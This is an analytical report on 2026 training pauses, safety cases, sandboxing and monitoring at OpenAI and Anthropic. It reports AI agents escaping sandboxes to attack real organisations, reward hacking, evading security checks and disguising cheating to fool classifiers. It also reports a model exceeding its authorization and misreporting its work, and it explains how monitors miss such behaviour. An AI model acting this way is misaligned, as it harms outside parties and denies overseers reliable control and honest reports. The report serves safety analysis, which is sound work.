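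The agent running the job in the September incident was already supposed to be offline, so the rule added no new restriction for that job. OpenAI did change how many barriers enforced the rule and how often it tested them.

When models train offline to search the web, they practice on a stored copy, which may not contain what they need. In September, the agent began looking elsewhere after its search tool returned unrelated results. The Hugging Face agents had also sought outside help with tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. Removing internet access can therefore increase a model's incentive to get out, unless engineers check that each task can be completed with the material provided.

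OpenAI based its position on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so it may relax the rule if these improve. The rule applies only during training, so a model can have wider internet access once employees start using it for practical work, subject to a separate review.

### OpenAI's guidelines for RL safety cases

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for what a safety case for frontier RL training should include. The company already had some form of safety case, since it had just reported that one had failed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* divides the technical safeguards into alignment training, containment and monitoring.

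For alignment training, OpenAI recommends having both agents and people check training tasks for flaws, and adjusting the automated graders to penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. The graders should not have access to the model's chain of thought. If they penalized a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing down the plan, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

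Developers should also measure how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which they block work. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its results will strongly support a safety case that is wrong.

For containment, OpenAI recommends repeatedly attacking sandboxes and the surrounding infrastructure with checkpoints from frontier training runs, so that the attacker is about as capable as the model the sandbox has to contain. Because this means running a potentially dangerous model in an environment that might not contain it, OpenAI requires a safety analysis first. The tests should include every service that a model could touch during training, including the stored copy of the web. Developers should keep records of agents' activity in unalterable storage, so that neither an agent nor a careless engineer can change them.

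The monitoring should run live and have high recall, which means catching nearly all real violations even if that produces many more false alarms. Suppose 100,000 agent sessions include ten real violations. A monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless sessions would produce about 109 alerts, about 100 of them false. Staff who have dismissed about eleven false alarms for each real one will be tempted to wait and see, so a high-recall monitor needs a firm rule about when to stop the job.

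According to IT之家, OpenAI also recommended that several senior managers review each safety case, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that any one of them be able to veto the run. It also recommended holding the managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This would give the people who most want the run to go ahead a personal reason to make it safe. It could also give them a reason to describe an incident as minor, which is another argument for records that nobody can edit.

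Another recommendation is that developers be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as producing training data or grading other models, because stopping a model does not remove its influence on models that have already learned from its output. OpenAI had trouble in July finding every running copy of its research model, which suggests how difficult such tracing can be.

The guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. They would not have applied to the Hugging Face incident, which began in an evaluation, but OpenAI later extended the safety case requirement to research jobs in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI called the guidelines initial, expected them to change, and was still working on a framework to turn them into rules. thezvi was unsure whether they would be enough but thought full implementation would put the industry far ahead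 of its current practice.

OpenAI calls a true safety case an "aspirational north star" because new and complicated behavior emerges at each level of capability. A model may become more inventive during RL training, so evidence collected at the start may come from a weaker model than the one that exists a month later, and the safety case has to be updated as training goes on. OpenAI said in November that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. The UK AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that capabilities have outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, particularly now that risks arise during development itself.

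There is a good argument for writing safety cases even before they meet aviation's standard. The September case was wrong about the network, but OpenAI had written the assumption down, so it could quickly see which other work depended on it. The danger is that managers may treat a document that falls short of a safety case as if it were one, and sign off on a claim that "the model cannot reach the internet" without asking how hard anyone has tried to disprove it.

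### Whether the pause was still partial

The pause was partial by the definition used here, because other work continued. OpenAI referred to "internal inference" in its statement about the restart, so the pause evidently did not extend to the models customers were using. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an update to two public models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on October 7, six days after training resumed. The status of pretraining is less clear. "All other training" would include it, but OpenAI mentioned only RL training and internal inference when it described what had resumed.

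For the most capable models, though, the pause was close to a full stop. Forlini reported that other research had continued during the two-week summer pause in RL training. In September, OpenAI also stopped evaluations and nearly all practical internal use of its top models.

OpenAI let customers use agents with internet access while forbidding that access to agents inside the company. The safety case explains most of the difference. For a public product, OpenAI relies on the model having finished its alignment training, on tests before release and on safeguards around the product, rather than on isolation from the internet. A gap in the research network therefore does not affect that argument.

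The same reasoning weakens the case for leaving less capable models out of the pause. If they trained behind the same network restrictions, their safety cases relied on the same failed assumption. OpenAI could reply that a weaker model is less likely to find the gap and would do less damage if it did, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which is weaker than Astra, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which models it counted as its most capable, so outsiders cannot tell whether Sol and similar models kept training while the gap was still open.

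## Anthropic's freezes and pauses in 2026

Anthropic held back parts of its work at least five times in 2026, using a different method each time. Only the measures it took after July closely resembled OpenAI's summer pauses. Two earlier measures dealt with faults in Anthropic's training tasks, which a stronger sandbox would not have fixed.

| When | What Anthropic held back | How or when work resumed |
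|---|---|---|
| February | Three days of RL on Mythos Preview, which it discarded | From an earlier checkpoint, with changes to the RL environments |
| April, for about a month | Changes to production RL environments | After each repaired environment passed a new certification |
| April to early summer | Most new product features, and the usual work of about 150 engineers | After each team met its exit criteria |
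| After the July incidents | Cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Under new monitoring and stronger isolation, with manual review for some environments |
| November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model | When Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |

### The February rollback

During RL, Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't, apparently because it had learned a general habit of addressing whoever might be grading it. It also exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty, by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

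These habits did little harm in themselves, but they showed that the model was learning to please its grader. The longer such a habit goes unnoticed, the more training a developer has to discard. Anthropic did not discover until late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, was prone to reward hacking. It then built tools to catch such behavior sooner. It started with a handful of classifiers (programs that sort behavior into acceptable and suspect) and eventually reviewed every training environment automatically before and during a run.

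Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint and also changed the environments, because the model could otherwise have learned the same habits again from the same tasks. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview had taken reckless actions, so these steps did not fix every fault in the model.

### The April freeze

By the spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. Its automated review flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and staff could not fix or filter out flaws as fast as new ones appeared.

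Anthropic also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. While tracing the problem to several misconfigurations in its training software, Anthropic found other faults that had built up in messy code.

Anthropic responded by freezing all changes to production environments while engineers rebuilt the software. A freeze helps because a review goes out of date when someone changes the environment or its underlying code. The staff responsible for each environment used the month to test and repair it. Every reward and environment must now follow an agreed specification, and technical safeguards make accidental training on the chain of thought less likely.

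The reviewers flagged over 10% of the environments in use, but the true share of flawed ones may have been higher. Some flaws never set off a warning, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

Suppose 100 of a hypothetical developer's 1,000 environments are flawed. Monitors flag 90 of the 100, but reviewers wrongly dismiss 18 of those warnings. The developer is left with 28 flawed environments, but would have had only 10 if the reviewers had accepted all 90 warnings. Anthropic has been tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning, which should help more in a case like this than a slightly better monitor would.

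### The spring security effort

In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to improve security, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company had concluded that its security risks were growing faster than its defenses. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and staff were using so many autonomous agents that the usual access controls and monitoring were no longer suitable.

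Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

This gate applied to people instead of workloads, so it didn't require any training run to stop, although the loss of researchers may have slowed some. The condition on their return also made it harder for managers to call engineers back when a product deadline approached. Anthropic did not publish the criteria in its August account, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

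The effort produced useful controls. Besides the network and account restrictions described earlier, Anthropic required internal services to verify each other's identity and retired some shared services. OpenAI took a similar step after agents used a shared server to get out of its research environment.

But the effort overlooked evaluations, particularly those run in other companies' environments. The earliest incidents Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, the month the effort began. A team could meet all of its exit criteria while a serious gap remained in an area the criteria didn't cover.

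### Stopping the cybersecurity evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on July 21 prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. Anthropic began this review on July 23, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That day, Anthropic found records suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations.

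Anthropic identified three incidents the next day. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems from a test environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access open. Anthropic had paused on suspicion, before it knew exactly what had happened. OpenAI's on-call staff, by contrast, had let a suspicious evaluation continue on June 27.

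The broad pause turned out to be justified. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some evaluations that also had internet access. In August, while preparing records for METR's independent investigation, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in an evaluation built by the same partner. If Anthropic had stopped only the evaluations behind the first three incidents, this one could have kept running. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

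Anthropic paused its internal evaluations only briefly. Before restarting them, it moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and introduced a live classifier that looks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster than OpenAI's August procedure, under which an agent could keep working for up to an hour after the first detection.

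When automatic blocking raises a false alarm during an evaluation, it ends a legitimate attempt. If the testers count that attempt as a failure, they will underestimate the model's abilities.

Anthropic later reported that its live monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. A separate set of monitors, which read the chain of thought afterwards for signs of sabotage and recklessness, missed the incident involving Mythos 5. The model's reasoning had led them to treat the environment as simulated and real harm as impossible. Anthropic was right to rely on live blocking when it restarted the evaluations.

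A review of Anthropic's recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tools to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find misconfigurations that models had used. On August 31 the evaluations were running again, while engineers were still correcting those faults. This was a reasonable risk, since none of the faults had led to harm outside the sandbox, but it meant the restart depended heavily on the new classifier.

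### Conditions for outside evaluators

External evaluations of unreleased models resumed by August 31, at most 39 days after Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic had asked every organization testing such models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows.

By default, the test must run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model being tested. Evaluators should check this before every evaluation. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop actions outside the agreed scope.

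Evaluators should also have the model try to escape the sandbox before the real test begins. The model first checks the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to get out under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This rehearsal should happen without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

Anthropic recommends a long rehearsal because evaluators may repeat a test thousands of times. If each run has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs succeeds is

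1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. A short rehearsal would probably miss a weakness that the full evaluation is likely to expose.

Another condition is that evaluators confirm each task is solvable, because an impossible task can lead a model to look elsewhere for a solution, as it did with OpenAI's agents in July.

Evaluators must state in the prompt which targets and actions the exercise allows. They should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, Anthropic had wrongly told Claude in its prompts that it had no access. A model that believes such a claim has a reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise, whereas an instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured. The model may not follow the instruction, so evaluators must also monitor each run and end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

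The practices did not yet cover everyone who had a model with reduced safeguards. On August 31, Anthropic was still preparing similar rules for partners with access to Mythos 5. That model had caused one of the July incidents and had also taken unauthorized actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access.

### Pausing higher-risk RL environments

Anthropic also paused higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for "several weeks" after the incidents. Anthropic gave no exact dates, but most RL had resumed by August 31. If the pause began no earlier than July 23 and lasted at least three weeks, it must have been in force from August 10 to 13.

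This makes Anthropic's public position at the time look odd. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were solid enough. That statement is compatible with a partial pause if Anthropic meant that its models' growing abilities did not yet require a general slowdown. But someone who heard only the statement would not have guessed that the company had probably just paused some of its training for weeks.

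In a statement quoted by Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Anthropic said it needed the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. When it disclosed the pause, some environments still needed manual review, and others needed an updated classifier. In the summary of its later assessment, Anthropic described renewed efforts to fix or remove bad environments but gave no date for resuming use of the paused ones.

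An RL run draws its tasks from many environments, so a developer can remove the riskiest environments and continue training on the rest. This is narrower than OpenAI's two-week pause in RL training, but the model still loses practice at whatever the removed tasks were meant to teach.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents had also changed. On July 30, it described them as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. If that had been the whole explanation, sealing the test environments would have been enough. A month later, Anthropic said the models had also used motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It suspected that flawed training environments were partly responsible.

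### The experiment with 80 flawed environments

To study the effects of such environments, Anthropic's researchers ran the experiment mentioned earlier, training a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 real environments known to be open to cheating. They then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some based on the UK AI Security Institute's incident and the attack on Hugging Face. Another language model generated the result of every tool call, so the model being tested could not affect real computers. The tested model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat.

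The researchers ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The earlier version's better behavior suggests that the additional training caused the change. The public models had also gone through RL, so flawed tasks are a better explanation than RL in general.

According to Anthropic's fuller account, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when it had no opportunity to earn a high reward by misbehaving. A safety test without an obvious grader could therefore miss the problem. The result is less alarming in one respect, because the researchers found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue rewards beyond the current task.

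Every environment in the experiment was flawed, so the results don't show how many flawed environments are safe. A few among thousands of sound tasks could have a much weaker effect. The tests were also simulations, and a model may behave differently when its actions have real effects.

Flawed environments may not fully explain what happened in July. Anthropic later found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Such reasoning appeared in some RL transcripts but did not become more common as training continued, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. More alignment training reduced it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about recklessness in pursuit of a score than about how biased reasoning leads a model to conclude that a real target is simulated.

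Despite these limits, the result is a good reason to gate RL environments as well as the infrastructure around them. If an environment's scoring rule rewards cheating, training in it can produce a model that is more willing to attack the next sandbox, even if a security team has found the current sandbox sealed, the network closed and the monitors working.

In the notation used earlier, the required controls R(*c*, *a*) depend on a model's capability and access. The experiment suggests adding what the model learned in training as a third variable. Two equally capable models with the same access may need different controls if one has learned to cheat. Certifying environments before a run is easier than strengthening the controls on every later job that uses the resulting model.

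However, certification alone would not have prevented the July incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, regardless of what the models had learned.

### Monitoring that does not teach evasion

Anthropic could not simply use its evaluation classifier in RL, because blocking actions during RL affects what the model learns. An attempt that ends in a block normally earns no reward, so training makes similar attempts less common. Blocks during an evaluation don't have this effect because the model's weights stay unchanged.

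The model can avoid a block by not cheating or by cheating in a way the classifier doesn't recognize. Training favors whichever earns more reward. In a hypothetical task, the model finds an honest solution 20% of the time. Cheating earns full reward unless the classifier catches it, and the classifier misses 5% of open cheating but 60% of disguised cheating.

| Approach (invented) | Average reward |
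|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.20 |
| Open cheating | 0.05 |
| Disguised cheating | 0.60 |

Training would push this model towards disguised cheating. Alarms could then become rarer while cheating increased, and the developer might think the classifier had solved the problem. The model could also use the same disguises later, in evaluations or internal work that rely on similar monitoring.

A developer could discard flagged attempts instead of giving them a score of zero. This would remove the penalty for getting caught, but undetected, disguised cheating would still earn a reward. It is safer to treat a flag as evidence of a faulty environment, remove that environment, and repair it so that neither obvious nor disguised cheating earns a reward. That takes time and human judgment, which may be one reason some of Anthropic's environments were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

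Anthropic wrote that it had modified its RL classifier "to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring", but did not explain how. Training on the chain of thought, one of the faults that led to the April freeze, carries a similar danger.

### The delay to pretraining

After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their summer pauses, an AI commentator known as Roon posted, "Next time let's do it proactively" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic says its next measure was proactive.

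Anthropic disclosed the delay on October 26 in the filing for its stock market listing. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the filing described a delay of "more than a month" to the pretraining of a new base model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the stated reason was to protect model weights and intellectual property from theft. The word "halts" is misleading because Anthropic was postponing a run it had planned to start in November.

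Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in an essay on November 30 that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It therefore delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

These dates allow for a wide range of delays. A delay of exactly six weeks could end in January only if the run had been due to start on November 20 or later. A delay from November 1 to January 31 would last 13 weeks.

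Amodei also wrote that the delay was not due to any incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred. The delay's stated purpose supports his account, since the July incidents did not involve stolen weights. NDTV's report could suggest otherwise because its opening sentence describes both the delay and the summer's incidents. The incidents probably did influence the standard that Anthropic set, since it had written on August 31 that they made improving its cybersecurity defenses more urgent than it had previously believed.

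Weight security must be in place before pretraining starts, because the run immediately produces weights that somebody could steal. Alignment work can also benefit from starting early, since some of it concerns the model's training data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and RL environments and has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Before using major new algorithms in training, it is also assessing whether they would make models harder to monitor. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others.

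Anthropic had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to tell how much safer this made the weights without knowing how serious the issues were.

Amodei promised to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. This condition is better than a fixed date, but he did not specify what progress would be enough to end the delay. Until February, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a rule that could stop pretraining until a defined security standard was in place. The company was now holding back a run for a similar reason, but by choice and without a comparable published standard.

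Other work continued at Anthropic, which released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, according to Tech Trenches. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", so he evidently intended a limited measure.

It is less clear how much the delay slowed Anthropic's research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on their later training anyway. If so, the computers meant for pretraining could run RL throughout the delay. Anthropic would still gain time to secure the next model's weights, but its existing models could keep getting more capable.

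## Reviews before a model is used inside the company or released

Anthropic's delay came before the model existed, but a developer can also withhold a finished model from its customers or its own employees. Outsiders seldom notice when a developer withholds a model from employees, because no customer is waiting for it.

Internal deployment needs its own review because a model's access can increase sharply when staff start using it, even though its weights don't change. In the notation used earlier, *a* rises while *c* stays constant, so R(*c*, *a*) can grow quickly.

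OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had rules for large internal deployments, but both companies' rules start from a capability rating. A model that OpenAI withdrew from staff use in 2026 caused trouble mainly because it was so persistent.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused employees' access to a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. OpenAI had allowed only limited internal use, which it monitored.

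OpenAI described two incidents. In one, the model got around its restrictions and posted benchmark results publicly, although its user had told it to post them only on Slack. In the other, it knowingly evaded a security check while trying to obtain answers that other systems had submitted privately. OpenAI's tests for internal deployment had not caught this kind of behavior.

In the first case the model had conflicting instructions, because the benchmark's rules called for a public post. Earlier models with the same instructions and sandbox had given up on posting, but the new one kept looking for about an hour until it found a way out. The earlier models' behavior was therefore poor evidence that the sandbox was secure.

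Withdrawing the model could not undo what it had already done. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other people working on the benchmark had seen it and used the method in their own record attempts. One of these attempts came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. This leak was harmless and may have helped the field, but a leak of private data would have been just as hard to reverse.

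OpenAI made four changes before it restored access:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.
- It made it easier for employees to inspect what the model had done and where the monitor had intervened.

The memory training dealt with a likely cause. OpenAI had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. Forgetting can't explain everything, though. In the second incident, the model wrote openly that it was trying to get past the security check.

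### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

Many controls on AI agents approve or block one action at a time. This works badly for an agent that runs for days, because a series of permitted actions can together do something nobody would have permitted. Suppose an employee tells an agent to keep a customer list inside the company. The agent is allowed to open the list, write a summary of it, and upload files to a website it uses for other work. A system that checks each action separately could approve all three, even if the uploaded file is the summary.

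A monitor that has access to the whole sequence can compare its likely outcome with the original instruction. When OpenAI's monitor flags a possible violation, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user knows best what the task was supposed to involve, but also wants it finished and may dismiss a warning too quickly. The rule OpenAI adopted in August for research jobs is safer in this respect because serious alerts go to on-call staff.

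To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity. It did not publish a catch rate, which would be hard to interpret because the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behavior in a replay. If a developer replays 20 incidents and the model misbehaves again in 12, a monitor that catches nine of those has a catch rate of 75%. Counting the eight replays without misbehavior as successes would raise the figure to 85%, even though the monitor had nothing to catch in them.

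In two of OpenAI's examples of low-severity actions, the harm was low partly because the model's attempts failed. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. In the other, it tried without good reason to enter computing environments belonging to other employees, and failed. The blogger Zvi later raised a similar concern about OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, arguing that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if something prevents it from succeeding. That is the better rule for a review that decides whether a model can be used or released, since the next attempt may succeed.

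OpenAI concluded from these tests that it could restore limited access. By July 20, the model had been back in use for several weeks and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards. That record was short and included only what the monitors and users had noticed. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative, then adjusted them to interrupt legitimate work less often. It did not say who had approved the model's return or what result would have kept it offline.

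The episode is still a good example of a successful partial pause. Because few people had the model and OpenAI was monitoring it, the company could find the problem, withdraw access and test its repairs before more people used it. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi praised OpenAI for the pause and its candor but objected to the general approach. He argued that if a model will circumvent restrictions whenever this helps it finish a task, catching each escape is not a lasting solution, because the model will get better at escaping.

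His objection applies more strongly to the monitor than to the alignment training, which was meant to change how the model behaves. But OpenAI built many of its new tests from failures it had already seen, so a model could pass all of them and still fail in a way nobody had recorded.

By early July, OpenAI had added whole-sequence monitoring to internal use of this model, but not to the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in that month.

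### Three stages and four layers of protection

On November 18, OpenAI described a scheme for all its frontier models. A model begins in research, moves to internal deployment, and may then go to external deployment. It needs a safety review before each move, and each review considers the safeguards as well as the model.

OpenAI groups its protections into four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Alignment makes the model less likely to attempt something harmful, while a sandbox limits what the model can reach if it tries. Blocking safeguards stop forbidden actions, and monitoring alerts people or other systems so that they can intervene. OpenAI wants several layers in place at once so that the model is still restrained if one fails.

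| Stage | How people use the model | What it may be able to reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in sandboxes | No live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work | The wider internet, Slack, company code and infrastructure | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
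| External deployment | People and organizations outside OpenAI use it | Whatever the product and its users allow, including files on their own computers | Alignment and system-level controls |

OpenAI relies more on sandboxing early on, when the model has not finished its alignment training and OpenAI cannot yet trust its behavior. Later, a tight sandbox limits useful work. The model needs access to the company's code to help engineers with it, and access to messages to arrange meetings. Once a model has legitimate access to something valuable, the developer depends more on the model's alignment to prevent misuse.

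Suppose a model in research attempts something harmful in 10% of long tasks. Its sandbox fails to contain 1% of these attempts, and monitoring misses 10% of those that get out. If these chances are independent, an uncaught breach happens in one in 10,000 tasks (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1).

Employees then start using the model for work that requires access to everything the sandbox had protected. The developer adds a blocking safeguard that misses 20% of harmful attempts, and keeps the same monitor. To keep the risk at one in 10,000, the rate of attempts must now be no higher than

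0.0001 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.005

or 0.5%. The model has to attempt harm 20 times less often than it did in research. All these figures are invented, but they show why alignment that is good enough for research may not be good enough for an employee's computer.

The layers also affect one another. A model that hides its reasoning well is harder to monitor, so a developer cannot assume the monitor's miss rate will stay the same from one model to the next. If the miss rate in the example doubled to 20%, the acceptable rate of attempts would fall to 0.25%. OpenAI therefore tests what it calls monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment.

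For internal deployment, OpenAI concentrates on stopping models from bypassing security restrictions, leaking data, or sending sensitive information to unauthorized destinations, IT之家 reports. By November, the company was monitoring every internal deployment in which a frontier model used tools. This includes employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Business Today.

### The evidence for each review

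The available evidence limits how good a review can be, and the best evidence about ordinary use doesn't exist until people start using the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, describes several kinds of evidence that inform the company's decisions about training and deployment.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behavior, and it may change or pause the run if the rate rises. This evidence is available before the first stage review, as are results from fixed tests that put the model in situations designed to provoke known failures. The tests for GPT-6.2, a later model family, cover bypassing restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, taking destructive actions, and carrying out unauthorized requests from other agents.

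OpenAI also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures that a fixed test would miss. An auditor changes the task or its surroundings, watches how the model responds, and adapts its next attempt. These audits have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can use the failures to check whether its safeguards would catch them. It plans to make these audits a core part of its safety cases.

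Developers can also use evidence from internal use to decide whether to release a model. Employees give the model long, untidy tasks that are difficult to imitate in a test, and monitors record how it behaves. The reviewers who first approve internal use do not yet have this evidence, so it makes sense to begin with a few users, as OpenAI did with its long-horizon model.

Internal use also misses some problems, because OpenAI's researchers use models for different work than most customers do and a rare failure may not appear for a long time. When a safeguard blocks the model, it hides what the model would have done otherwise. To compare models more fairly, OpenAI has them continue from the same set of real conversations, with identifying details removed. If the model uses tools, another language model imitates the tools' responses, but mistakes in the imitation can reveal to the model being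 tested that the situation isn't real.

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, though not always better. In one OpenAI study, models that often reason about how someone might be evaluating them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often each would misbehave.

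Reviewers can rely on a ranking to check whether a new model behaves worse than the previous one. If they require fewer than one serious violation in 10,000 tasks, they need a trustworthy rate, which is much harder to get. But a developer that relies on comparison could approve each model for being no worse than the last one, even if the last one was not safe enough.

OpenAI does not state a pass mark in its account of these measurements. It combines the evidence and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also warns that evidence good enough for one generation may not be enough for the next. Under the November scheme, decisions "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, so the published wording does not guarantee that the group will review every advance.

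### GPT-6.1 Astra and the release gate

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring out in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons, both based on comparisons with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive, because it did not always give users an accurate account of what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at staying within its authorization. It would continue a task without permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this might be unsafe.

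The two faults are worse together. If an agent exceeds its authority but reports this honestly, the user can correct it and may be able to reverse the damage. The user loses that chance if the agent leaves the unauthorized step out of its report.

The second fault may have been connected to an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards only finished work could teach a model to treat a missing permission as an obstacle to push through.

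The decision stopped the release but not the model's development. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would look for the root cause, then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behavior. It planned to use the same base model, which is the model that pretraining produces before reinforcement learning, for future versions of GPT-6.

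Starting again from the base model makes sense if the faults came from reinforcement learning (RL), since the base model would not have learned them. But the new model could learn the same faults if it were trained on the same flawed tasks, as Anthropic recognized when it changed its RL environments after the February rollback. OpenAI's search for the cause was therefore more important to the next model's safety than the cancellation.

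OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra as a product without stopping a particular research job, so this was not a partial pause as defined here. According to Zvi, Sam Altman described the cancellation on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. That is partly fair, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back.

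The coverage did not make clear whether OpenAI's employees could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said that the company's bar was particularly high when it released models to users, which suggests that a model can fail the release review and still be acceptable inside the company. One argument for a lower internal bar is that OpenAI can choose which employees get a model, watch how they use it and withdraw it quickly. However, an agent that exceeds its authority can do more damage with access to OpenAI's infrastructure than with access to one customer's spreadsheets, so a lower bar is reasonable only if OpenAI limits the model's internal access accordingly.

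OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional projects. OpenAI had hoped to reuse GPT-6.1's base model, but the article doesn't say whether Astra uses it.

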